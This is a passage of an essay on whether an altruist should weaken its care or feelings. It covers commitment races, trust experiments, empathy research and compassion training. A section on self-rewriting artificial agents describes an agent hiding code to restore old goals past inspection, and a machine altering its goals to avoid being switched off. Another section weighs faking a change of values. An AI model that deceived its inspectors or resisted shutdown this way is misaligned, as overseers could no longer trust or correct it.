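The two formulas he mentions can give very different answers. Suppose two relief agencies have to share 100 trucks, and the second has enough drivers for only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each agency 50 trucks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have used. Those maximums are 100 and 50 trucks, so the first agency gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each director has committed herself to fighting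 anyone who demands more than the formula favouring her agency allows, neither can accept the other's offer. Neither agency then gets any trucks, even if both directors are devoted to the people they serve.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this, because the pressure to commit first may lead them to bind themselves before they are wise enough to avoid such mistakes. He says people seldom ruin each other this way because they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an artificial agent could do it by altering its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't make herself do it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

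A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, first proposed that agents could escape the race by not simulating one another until they had committed themselves. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a more modest claim, that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. This would still be valuable. If two agents are dividing 100 trucks, and one has committed to getting 52 and the other to getting 50, they should be able to resolve the overlap of two trucks without losing the other 98.

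## Whether others can see a change of values, and what they reward

An altruist that makes itself care less about others to deter kidnappers gains nothing if they don't notice. In the ransom case, the change was worth making only if the gang would miss it less than one time in four. Any change of values meant to influence other people works only if they notice it, believe it is real, and respond as the altruist hoped.

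### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank has the best-known theory of how people show each other what they value. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he points out that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust, even though a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar.

People sometimes need to commit themselves to doing something that will later seem unattractive, such as repaying a loan when the lender has no proof of it. Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* argues that emotions bind people to such commitments. Someone who would feel wretched about cheating a friend keeps her word even when she could gain by breaking it. Someone with a fierce temper will chase a thief across town to recover a cheap umbrella. Because these feelings show in the face and voice and are hard to fake,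 other people can seek out the honest woman as a partner and avoid stealing from the angry man.

Suppose two partners earn $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector earns $3 and the cooperator earns nothing. If people meet at random and can't tell cooperators from defectors, defectors earn $1 more than cooperators on average. If cooperators can recognise each other, they pair up and earn $2 each, while the defectors are left with each other and earn $1 each.

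In Frank's model, checking a partner also takes effort. If checking costs 25 cents, a cooperator who checks earns $1.75. But once more than 87.5% of people are cooperators, she can expect more than $1.75 from a random partner, so she stops checking and defectors start to do well again. The theory therefore predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

It also creates a problem for self-edits, because a feeling is convincing only if its owner can't turn it on and off. If the man who always pays his brother's debts could become hard-hearted just by deciding to, he could reverse the change the same way, so his brother would have little reason to take it seriously.

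Critics doubt that signs of feeling can stay reliable. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, note that it is not enough for the signs to be hard for cheats to imitate, since any cheat who found an easy way to do it would prosper. Collins, reviewing the book in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, suspects that emotion is easy to fake and notes that many psychopaths can seem trustworthy. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, ask how much of the theory still holds if its game-theoretic model is wrong.

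*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank by separating his account of how emotions govern behaviour from his model of how cooperators prosper in evolution. An altruist deciding whether to change its care for others can ignore the evolutionary model, which concerns reproductive success, because it needs to know whether people will notice the change.

### What people can tell from a conversation

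Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the theory in 1993 with 99 participants. They put strangers in groups of three and gave them 30 minutes to talk. Everyone knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for the dollar amounts above. Participants could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Each participant also predicted what the other two would do.

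People cooperated 74% of the time. When participants predicted cooperation, they were right 81% of the time. When they predicted defection, they were right 57% of the time, although only 26% of choices were defections. Overall, about 76% of predictions were correct, compared with about 65% if participants had made the same mix of predictions at random. But when the other person defected, participants had expected cooperation roughly six times out of ten.

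That is probably not accurate enough to make honesty profitable. Suppose people cooperate with everyone they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. With the error rates from the experiment, a cooperator would earn about $1.78 per game and a defector about $2.19. If people could instead refuse to play with anyone they distrusted, and refused games earned nothing, both would earn about $1.78. *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) similarly reports that people predict each other's choices better than chance, yet selfish players earn more than conditional cooperators. It concludes that evolution would favour selfishness. In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) responds to this challenge to his view that altruism can benefit the altruist if others can reliably recognise it.

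*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three more experiments of this type. Two found evidence of accurate prediction and one did not. In a combined analysis of these three, the original experiment and two earlier replications, the odds that a participant predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a cooperator as for a defector (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, if participants expected cooperation from 70% of defectors, they would expect it from about 84% of cooperators. People can therefore predict slightly better than chance whether a stranger will cooperate, but they tend to expect more cooperation than they get.

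This modest ability may disappear when people don't know what to look for. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. Participants guessed correctly how the others had treated them in 109 of 206 cases, when chance would have given about 108. They seem to have relied on their own behaviour, since in 87% of cases they expected the other person to make the same choice, to cooperate or defect, that they had made towards that person. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the face or hands, which earlier researchers had linked to untrustworthiness, did not predict who would defect.

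None of these experiments tested whether people can spot a change in someone's values. An altruist's brother can compare what he sees now with decades of experience, which should help him, but he may also keep expecting the man he has always known. Sparks and colleagues had too few participants who already knew each other to tell whether acquaintance helps. Strangers are even less able to notice a change. If kidnappers misread a hardened altruist as often as participants in the 1993 experiment misread defectors, they would miss the change well over a quarter of the time.

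### Which values people trust

Even if people notice a change, they may not reward it. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people rated those who refused to push him as more moral and trustworthy than those who would, and preferred them as partners. Their experiments had more than 2,400 participants in total.

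The experiments also included a trust game, in which a participant hands money to a partner, the experimenters multiply it, and the partner decides how much to return. Participants handed over more money to partners who had refused to sacrifice one person to save several, and they were more confident of getting it back. A person who would make the sacrifice lost less trust if they found the decision hard. So an altruist who has trained away its distress may look less trustworthy even if it makes the same choices as before.

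Consequentialists may be willing to harm one person to save others, but many also want to help strangers as readily as family, which seems much less sinister. In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist*, Everett, Nadira Faber, Julian Savulescu and Crockett (2018) compared reactions to the two attitudes across four studies with 2,086 participants. In one scenario, a grandmother could give money to her grandson or to a malaria charity. People clearly preferred partners who rejected harming one person to save many. They had a weaker preference for partners who favoured family, which appeared when they were choosing a friend or spouse but not a political leader.

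A later experiment in 22 countries, published by Everett and colleagues in 2021, found an even sharper contrast for leaders. Its 23,929 participants considered dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaders who would sacrifice some people to save more lost trust, while leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, whatever their nationality, gained it. A health minister who became more partial to win trust would probably be making a mistake, though the same change might make her more attractive as a friend.

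In *What We Owe to Family*, Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young (2020) found that participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, when only one person needed help. But they thought worse of someone who helped a stranger *instead of* a relative, unless the person's role required impartiality, in which case they thought better of them. So people seem to dislike concern for strangers only when it leads someone to neglect an obligation.

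Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) used a similar dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. People expected those who refused to sacrifice the person to be more trustworthy and generous in economic games, but they were not. An altruist could therefore adopt a strict rule against harming people and win more trust without becoming more reliable.

### Resentment of do-gooders

Some people dislike altruists for being too good. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. Meat eaters who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior tended to give more negative words. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them.

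Generous people can also annoy those who benefit from their generosity. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had groups in 16 cities contribute to a common fund, then let members pay to punish each other. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, participants punished generous contributors heavily. Craig Parks and Asako Stone (2010) found that people often wanted to expel a group member who gave a lot and took little, either because the member made them look bad or because the behaviour broke the group's norms. Pat Barclay and Aleta Pleasant (2018) found that participants punished generous people more when competing to be chosen as partners.

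This resentment gives an altruist a reason to be tactful, but usually not a reason to care less. If people resent a vegetarian because they expect her to look down on them, she can stop commenting on what they eat and still not eat meat. The problem is harder when a group objects to the generous behaviour itself. A member who always gives the maximum might do better to match the others' contributions and give the rest elsewhere.

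### Gaining trust without caring less

Suppose a wife wants her husband to put her before strangers. He currently gives her and strangers a care weight of 0.5 each. He could lower the strangers' weight to 0.1 or raise hers to 0.9. The table shows how he would spend an evening. Staying at home would be worth 10 units to her. Volunteering at a shelter would be worth 15 units to the people there on an ordinary evening and 30 in an emergency.

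| His weights | Ordinary evening | Emergency at the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Wife 0.5, strangers 0.5 | Shelter (7.5 against 5) | Shelter (15 against 5) |
| Wife 0.5, strangers 0.1 | Home (5 against 1.5) | Home (5 against 3) |
| Wife 0.9, strangers 0.5 | Home (9 against 7.5) | Shelter (15 against 9) |

The husband will come home on ordinary evenings whether he loves his wife more or cares less about everyone else, but if he loves her more, he will still help strangers in an emergency. Strangers lose something either way, but if he wants to be a more trustworthy husband, he should love his wife more rather than care less about everyone else.

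An altruist can also win trust by adopting a rule against harming people, without lowering any care weight. Few people ever have to decide whether to push someone off a bridge to save others, so the rule would hardly limit the good most altruists can do. It could be far more limiting for someone who often has to harm some people to protect others, such as a general.

Bargaining may reward the opposite change. The brother who lives off the man's generosity will look for work only if the man seems hard. But the man's wife may be alarmed to see him become hard, and he can't choose which of them notices. If he lowers his care weight for his brother to end the debts, any trust he loses at home reduces what he gains. If he instead adopted a rule about debts alone, his wife would learn less from it about how he might one day treat her.

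### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An artificial agent might be able to prove its values directly. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could show others its code, or rewrite the code to make its goals easier to read. Agents that wanted to keep other details private could submit their code to a program that revealed only their utility functions. Even an agent that hid its code would probably reveal some of its values through its actions, and it would have to act against its own interests to mislead people.

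But an agent that can rewrite itself can also cheat in ways a blushing human can't. It could make a real change that passes every inspection of its current goals, and also hide near its code a computer virus that would later restore the old goals. The agent may be telling the truth when it says it has changed. Once it has its new goals, it won't want the old ones back, so the virus has to work against the agent's will.

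Miller and colleagues tell a story about a machine that at first wants only to make paperclips. To stop its programmers from turning it off, it changes its goals to include their welfare and later the welfare of humanity. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, but it worries that its earlier self may have planted a device to change its goals back. It doesn't remember doing so, but its memories could have been falsified by its earlier self. It uses a lot of computing power to search for the device, and briefly considers destroying itself in case there is one.

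Other agents also worry that an agent that seems to have changed has a hidden device that will switch it back. Suppose a partner would gain 10 units from working with an agent that has really changed, but lose 40 if the agent later switched back. The partner will work with it only if it thinks the chance of a hidden device is below 20%. An altruist that has changed sincerely may still gain nothing if it can't convince partners of this. They will want evidence that is hard to fake, and both sides will have to spend resources looking for it.

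An agent's ability to change its values also gives others less reason to rely on its reputation for honesty. People trust a merchant partly because one public fraud could ruin her. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent could break a promise and then win back trust by visibly changing its values, so it would have less to lose by breaking the promise.

For an altruist, these precautions conflict with the restoration test. A man who hardens himself towards his brother passes that test if he is ready to soften again when his brother needs it. But a brother who wants money will try to exploit that readiness. A change the man could never undo would be the most convincing, but also the most dangerous if he had misjudged what his brother needed.

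### When silence gives an agent away

Once agents can prove their values, those that decline to do so look suspicious. Miller and colleagues imagine that before a first date, a business deal or a criminal trial, you could cast a spell on yourself that forces you to tell the truth. If everyone knows about the spell and you don't cast it, people will trust you less than if it did not exist.

Suppose four people apply to look after an elderly woman, and their care weights for her are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If none of them can prove their weight, her family expects 0.5 from each. If a test that reveals the weights becomes available, the applicant with 0.8 takes it. The family now expects 0.4 from each of the others, so the applicant with 0.6 takes it too. That lowers the expectation to 0.3, which gives the applicant with 0.4 a reason to take it. If the last applicant declines the test, the family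 can still infer a weight of 0.2. Game theorists call this unraveling.

Being known to be unable to lie can hurt an altruist that has something worth hiding. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who isn't sure only raids the fields. Suppose the people inside lose 3 units in a raid and 10 if the castle falls. If everyone knows the agent can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids, so the people lose 3. If everyone knows the agent cannot lie, it announces when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The people then lose 10 half the time, or 5 on average. An altruist that gave up the ability to lie in order to win trust would therefore have made them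 worse off.

### Pretending to have changed

An altruist that wants to win trust can do better by pretending to change than by changing, just as a defender can do better with a good enough bluff. Suppose a group's trust would let an altruist do 20 units more good, but actually becoming more partial would do 6 units of harm to outsiders. Changing would then do 14 units of net good. Pretending would do the full 20 if it worked, but if the group found out, the altruist would lose those 20 units and do 10 units of damage to its other projects. If *d* is the chance of discovery, the expected value of pretending is 20 − 30*d*, which is more than 14 when *d* is below 20%.

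By this calculation, pretending will often look like the best option in short dealings with strangers, who are poor at spotting defectors, but less so with a spouse or an old friend, who has years to notice. Pretending is also easiest to defend when the audience has no right to the truth. For example, an altruist that convinces kidnappers it would never pay a ransom protects its friend and wrongs hardly anyone.

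A husband might instead only pretend to put his wife first. She may give up a job or move to another country because she believes him, and he would be making those choices for her by controlling what she knows. If he counts her welfare at all, he has to count what she would lose by relying on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. He could also tell her honestly that he will be at home most evenings but will leave when someone's life is in danger. She might trust him less than if he had lied well, but she could decide for herself whether what he offered was enough.

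Pretence also makes it harder for sincere altruists to win trust if people learn that altruists often fake loyalty when they think it will do more good. Altruists have more reason than most to worry about this, because people already suspect that someone who cares about everyone will deceive one person to help several others, and the wife will have that suspicion confirmed if she discovers the pretence.

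## Whether weaker feeling leads to better help

An altruist might have reason to feel less even if nobody else noticed, because strong feeling may lead it to help the wrong people. A woman who sees a television appeal for one injured boy might give him $200 that could have bought mosquito nets for forty families. If the appeal had moved her less, she might have bought the nets instead, or she might have kept the money.

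### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks people would do more good if they felt less of other people's pain. In the essay *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2014) uses "empathy" to mean experiencing the world as someone else does, and especially feeling what they feel. He does not object to kindness or to what psychologists call cognitive empathy, which is working out what other people think and want. He recommends compassion, a more distant concern for others that does not involve sharing their pain.

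Bloom's main complaint is that empathy is biased. People feel it most easily for those who are near, attractive or similar to themselves, and they cannot feel it for a crowd. The American Scholar's review of *Against Empathy* gives two of his examples. People easily feel for a baby who has fallen down a well, but struggle to feel for the billions whom climate change will harm. And after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, well-wishers sent the survivors gifts worth millions of dollars. Bloom would prefer people to weigh costs and benefits. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, another review of the book, his model is effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to give where their money will do the most good.

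Whether feeling less would achieve this depends on how much people would do for strangers without strong feeling. Suppose the $200 would do 10 units of good for the boy, or 5 units for each of the forty families, which is 200 units in total. Keeping the money is worth 4 units to the woman. The appeal makes her act as if her care weight were 1 for the boy and 0.01 for each family, so she gives to the boy, which she values at 10, rather than keep the money at 4 or give to the families at 2.

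If she trained herself to feel no more for him than for the families, she would value giving to him at only 0.1 and would keep the money. Feeling less for him would lead her to give the money to the families only if her weight for each of them was above 0.02.

### A child on a waiting list

An experiment about a waiting list supports Bloom's claim that feeling makes people partial. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. They asked some participants to stay objective as they listened and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Each participant could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73% moved her, compared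 with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective.

The participants who moved Sheri because they felt sympathy for her agreed with the others that moving her was less fair and less moral than leaving her where she was. Their sympathy seems to have changed their choice but not their view of what was right.

However, the experiment raises a problem for Bloom's remedy. Batson calls the feeling he studies "empathic concern", which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes as an emotion directed at someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. This is much closer to the compassion Bloom recommends than to the shared pain he warns against. If warm concern for Sheri is enough to make people push her ahead of sicker children, compassion alone will not make them fair, and they will also need a rule about who goes first.

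The participants could choose only who got help, so the experiment does not show whether people who feel less also give less.

### One victim or many

In the first experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 121 people on a university campus earned $5 for filling in a survey and could keep the money or donate any of it to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read a short description of her. Half of each group first read a brief explanation that people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics.

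In another experiment, 165 people first answered questions meant to influence their frame of mind. Some did simple sums, while others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". The table shows the average gift in both experiments.

| Before the appeal | Gift after statistics | Gift after Rokia's story |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the bias | $1.26 | $1.36 |
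| Questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |
| Sums | $1.54 | $1.19 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less. They gave hardly any more in response to the statistics, so the average gift across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31. The woman with the $200 does the same when she stops feeling for the boy and keeps her money. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 after Rokia's story alone but $1.43 when the statistics appeared alongside it.

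A smaller gift can do more good if it goes to a better cause. To do as much good with $1.36 as with $2.83, a donor has to find a charity that does at least 2.1 times as much good with each dollar. A careful donor might manage this, but in the experiment all the money went to Save the Children, so the lesson only reduced the amount the charity received.

The lesson also seems to have worked without making people feel less. Those who read it reported being about as upset and sympathetic as those who had not. It may instead have persuaded them to rely less on their feelings when deciding how much to give. An altruist that doesn't want its feelings to determine whom it helps should therefore be careful not to weaken their influence on whether it helps at all.

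But more recent work casts doubt on whether people favour identified victims. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between whether a victim was identified and how much help people gave. In one experiment with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002.

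Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the findings about Rokia. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists their attempt as failed in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. In the original experiment, whether people were shown Rokia or statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts. In the replication, the best estimate was zero and the upper limit was 0.3%. If people don't favour identified victims, lessons can't remove that favouritism, so the evidence that they make people callous is weak too.

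In another influential study, Kogut and Ritov found in 2005 that people offered the most help to a single sick child with a name and a photograph. When researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, the amount participants offered did not clearly depend on whether they read about one child or eight, or on whether they saw names and photographs. They offered somewhat less to children described as Russian than to those described as American. The money was imaginary and participants could offer at most $5, so the repeat experiment may have missed some differences.

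The evidence for a bias towards people like oneself therefore looks better than the evidence for a bias towards a single named victim. People also seem to pay too little attention to how many people need help. If they offer the same amount to save eight children as to save one, they offer only an eighth as much per child. But the participants felt no more sympathy for eight children than for one, so weakening their sympathy for a single child would not have helped the group.

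Small and colleagues suggest that careful thought may help most where people start with little sympathy. They cite a 2002 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which participants decided who should get subsidised AIDS drugs. When a second task kept participants busy, liberals and conservatives both gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness. When they had time to think, liberals helped those patients as much as they helped the others. Thinking led these liberals to help more without having to reduce their feelings.

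### Doctors who react less

In medicine, strong feeling might interfere with help, since doctors often have to hurt patients to treat them. Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of physicians and non-physicians as they looked at pictures of body parts being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton bud. The non-physicians' brains responded differently to the two kinds of picture within about a tenth of a second, and again slightly later. The physicians' brains showed no such difference. Decety and colleagues suggest that physicians learn to dampen their reaction, and that this may free some of their attention for helping the patient.

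The study does not show that the physicians help patients any better, because nobody in it treated a patient. It also does not show that medical work caused the difference, since people who are calm around needles may be more likely to become physicians. A weaker response to a picture does not necessarily mean less concern for a real patient, because a physician who has given thousands of injections may find needles unremarkable. According to The Psychologist, the researchers warned that constantly suppressing emotions could be stressful for doctors and could strain their relationships with patients.

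Studies of patients mostly suggest that empathy helps. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* (Licciardone, Tran and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,470 adults with chronic low back pain for 12 months. Patients with very empathic physicians reported less pain, better functioning and a better quality of life than patients with slightly empathic ones. A physician's empathy was more strongly associated with good results than opioids, surgery or non-drug treatments. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 455 studies that also linked greater empathy to better results for patients.

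These associations may exaggerate what empathy does. A patient whose back has improved may think better of her doctor, and a doctor may find it easier to be warm towards patients who are recovering. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) combined 13 trials that tried to improve how clinicians and patients dealt with each other. The average benefit to health was a real but small 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, the average patient in the intervention groups would do better than about 54% of patients in the comparison groups.

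The answer also depends on what counts as empathy. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* compared patients' and clinicians' ratings of how much empathy the clinician had shown. Patients gave an average of 85 out of 100, clinicians gave themselves 62, and the two sets of ratings were barely correlated (0.12). Patients who saw more empathy were less anxious after the consultation and more satisfied with it, but the clinicians' own ratings predicted neither outcome.

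So a doctor probably does not have to feel a patient's pain to help, but it matters whether the patient finds the doctor attentive and understanding. Bloom could accept this, because he does not argue against understanding people. A surgeon who has learned not to flinch may serve her patients well if she still listens to them, but she will probably serve them worse if they notice only that she has become cold.

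### What feeling contributes

Bloom's critics reply that feeling motivates people to help, and that people can then use reason to decide how. Small and colleagues similarly suggest that favouring identified victims may be a "second best" arrangement, because it misdirects some aid but also brings in money that nobody would otherwise give. A charity can put one child on its posters and spend the donations on a programme for thousands.

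Reasoning can also favour some people over others. According to Bloom, white Southerners' empathy for white people supposedly attacked by Black people was an important cause of racist violence. According to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, however, cold, calculated terrorism caused much more of it. People who felt less could still have worked out whom it suited them to terrorise.

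Evidence about people who do a great deal for strangers suggests that a person can both feel strongly and choose carefully. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists said they gave away about 16% of their income, the organ donors 10% and the public 4%.

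The effective altruists did better than the public on tests of reasoning, while the organ donors reported more concern for others. Yet when participants divided money between effective and ineffective causes, both groups chose the effective ones more often than the public did. Within each group, people who scored higher on empathy gave more to the effective causes, even after Law and colleagues allowed for differences in reasoning.

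Among effective altruists and the public, people who scored higher on reasoning gave away a smaller share of their income when the analysis controlled for empathy. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may mainly influence where people give, not how much. If they are right, someone who replaced feeling with calculation might choose better charities but give less.

However, the study only shows which traits go together. Giving might make people more compassionate, or their upbringing might encourage both. The study's overall measure of empathy also combined warm concern with awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits, so the result is weak evidence about sharing other people's pain. The organ donors may be motivated by the compassion that Bloom recommends.

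### Choosing by rule, giving from feeling

This evidence suggests that an altruist who wants to help more effectively should usually leave its feelings as they are but rely on them less when choosing whom to help. If a rule had fixed the order of the waiting list in Batson and colleagues' study, participants' sympathy for Sheri would not have affected it. Even the participants who moved her up the list thought doing so was less fair, so many of them might have supported such a rule beforehand.

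A donor's rule has to let some of the money go to whatever made her want to give. If the woman who saw the appeal had to send all $200 to the forty families, she would value the gift at only 2, less than the 4 she gets from keeping the money. Suppose instead that she splits every gift equally between the person who moved her and the charity she thinks does the most good. If half the money does half as much good for each, she values the gift at 5 + 1 = 6, so she still gives. Her $200 then does 105 units of good, instead of the 10 it would do if it all went to the boy, and she need not feel any less for him.

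When the feeling itself gets in the way, as it did for the burns surgeon, feeling less is a better solution than adopting a rule. She hesitated when a patient cried out, and a rule about whom to treat first would not have stopped that.

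## Whether weaker feeling lets people go on helping

The hospice nurse's grief, unlike the burns surgeon's hesitation, may do no harm to the patient she is caring for, and some patients may find it comforting. Patients lose her care later, when she cannot face another death and resigns.

Suppose she lasts three years at full effort, giving three years' worth of care. If she could last ten years at 70% of that effort, she would give seven years' worth. Even if she lasted only five years, she would give 3.5, so the change would be worthwhile even if it kept her in the job only two years longer.

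These figures rest on three assumptions, and her patients could lose if any of them is false:

1. Easing off is what keeps her in the job. If low pay would drive her out after three years anyway, 70% effort gives her patients only 2.1 years' worth.
2. Care is worth as much later as it is now. In an epidemic, each year might count for half as much as the year before. Three years at full effort would then be worth 1.75, and ten years at 70% about 1.4.
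3. The hospice cannot easily replace her. If equally good nurses were always ready to take over, patients would get full effort for all ten years.

The figures also don't show whether she should work fewer hours, be less upset when patients suffer, or care less about whether they suffer at all. If being less upset let her work at full effort for ten years, she would give more than she could by cutting her hours. The best choice therefore depends on what is wearing her out.

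### Distress and compassion

Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, distinguish two reactions to seeing someone suffer. Empathic distress is sharing the person's suffering almost as if it were one's own, which feels bad and makes people want to get away. Compassion is a sensitivity to suffering that comes with a wish to relieve it. A nurse who feels compassion sits down with the patient instead of looking for a reason to leave the room, as a distressed nurse does. Bloom draws much the same distinction.

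Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2014), in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, tried to produce both reactions in the same people. For about a week, 25 women practised feeling other people's suffering as if it were their own, using phrases such as "I share your pain". They then practised compassion for a week by wishing people well. A comparison group of 28 women spent both weeks on memory exercises. Before the training and after each week, the women watched short films in a brain scanner, some of people in distress and others of people going about their day. After each film, they rated how good and how bad they felt and how much they empathised.

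A week of sharing pain made the women feel worse, even during the films of everyday life. After the week of compassion practice, their negative feelings returned to their starting level and their positive feelings increased, including when they watched people suffer. In the scans, sharing pain increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, regions that earlier studies had linked to witnessing pain. Compassion practice increased activity in separate regions, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which researchers associate with affection and reward.

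Zeng, Chio and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, class the study as non-randomised and note that women who practised more did not change more. A bigger problem is that every woman practised sharing pain first and compassion second, so some of the recovery may have come from stopping the first exercise. A group that rested during the second week would have shown how much. The women also knew which feelings they were practising, which may have influenced their ratings. Two weeks of practice and film clips are very different from years in a hospice, so the study does not show that compassion prevents burnout.

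In an earlier experiment that Klimecki and Singer describe, the participants practised only compassion, so they had nothing to recover from. Their positive feelings again increased, but their negative feelings while watching people suffer stayed as strong as before. Researchers also asked experienced Buddhist meditators to try two ways of handling upsetting films, and found a similar contrast. Thinking about the events differently reduced their negative feelings the most, while compassion increased their positive feelings the most.

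So a nurse who learned compassion this way might not be dulling her feelings at all. She might still be sad when a patient dies, but she would also feel warmth towards him, which might make it easier to stay.

### Whether compassion training makes people help more

Feeling better would do little for the nurse's patients if it also made her help them less. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011), people played a computer treasure hunt in which they could use a scarce key to open a gate for another player. Players helped more after short compassion training, but not after memory training. Those who practised compassion more at home also gave more help to players who could not help them in return. However, Zeng and colleagues report that neither group gave more after its training when people simply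 decided how much money to give away.

*Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2013) compared compassion training with training in reappraisal, which means reinterpreting stressful events so that they feel less bad. The study randomly assigned volunteers to practise one or the other for 30 minutes a day for two weeks.

The volunteers then watched an online game in which a player with $10 gave only $1 to somebody who had nothing. Each volunteer had $5 and could spend any of it to make that player give the victim twice the amount spent. Volunteers who had practised compassion spent $1.14 on average, which left the victim with about $3.28. Those who had practised reappraisal spent an average of $0.62, which left the victim with about $2.24.

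The other players were not real, and Weng and colleagues excluded the 15 of 56 volunteers who suspected this, leaving 41. They did not measure generosity before the training, so reappraisal might have made people less generous, although the compassion group also spent more than a separate sample with no training. Since the money came from a player who had behaved unfairly, some volunteers may have wanted to punish that player more than to help the victim.

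Among volunteers who had practised compassion, those who became less agitated by pictures of suffering tended to spend more on the victim (a correlation of −0.45 between the change in agitation and the amount spent). Among those who had practised reappraisal, there was almost no relationship (0.09). With about 20 people in each group, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that being less upset goes with helping more only when something else keeps the person's attention on the victim. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* reports a related pattern, in which looking longer at suffering went with less activity in a region that included the anterior insula after compassion training, but with more after reappraisal training.

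The ReSource Project tested much longer training. Over nine months, participants took three-month courses in attention, understanding other people's minds, and gratitude and compassion. In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) measured what participants did to benefit others separately from what they did to uphold norms such as fairness. According to *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior*, training in loving-kindness increased altruistic behaviour but did not affect behaviour that followed norms. This makes it less likely that a wish to punish unfairness fully explains the result in Weng's game.

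Compassion training may not be the only kind that makes people more likely to help. Klimecki and Singer describe an experiment in which people trained in mindfulness, like those trained in compassion, were more likely to give up their seat to someone on crutches. None of these experiments followed people for years in a job like the nurse's, but they do make it unlikely that people have to be miserable about suffering to do something about it.

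### Burnout among doctors and nurses

Burnout is a state of exhaustion that comes from work. Researchers commonly divide it into emotional exhaustion, a reduced sense of accomplishment, and depersonalisation, which means becoming cold or cynical towards the people one is supposed to help. *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students* (Cairns, Isham and Zachariae, 2024) uses this division.

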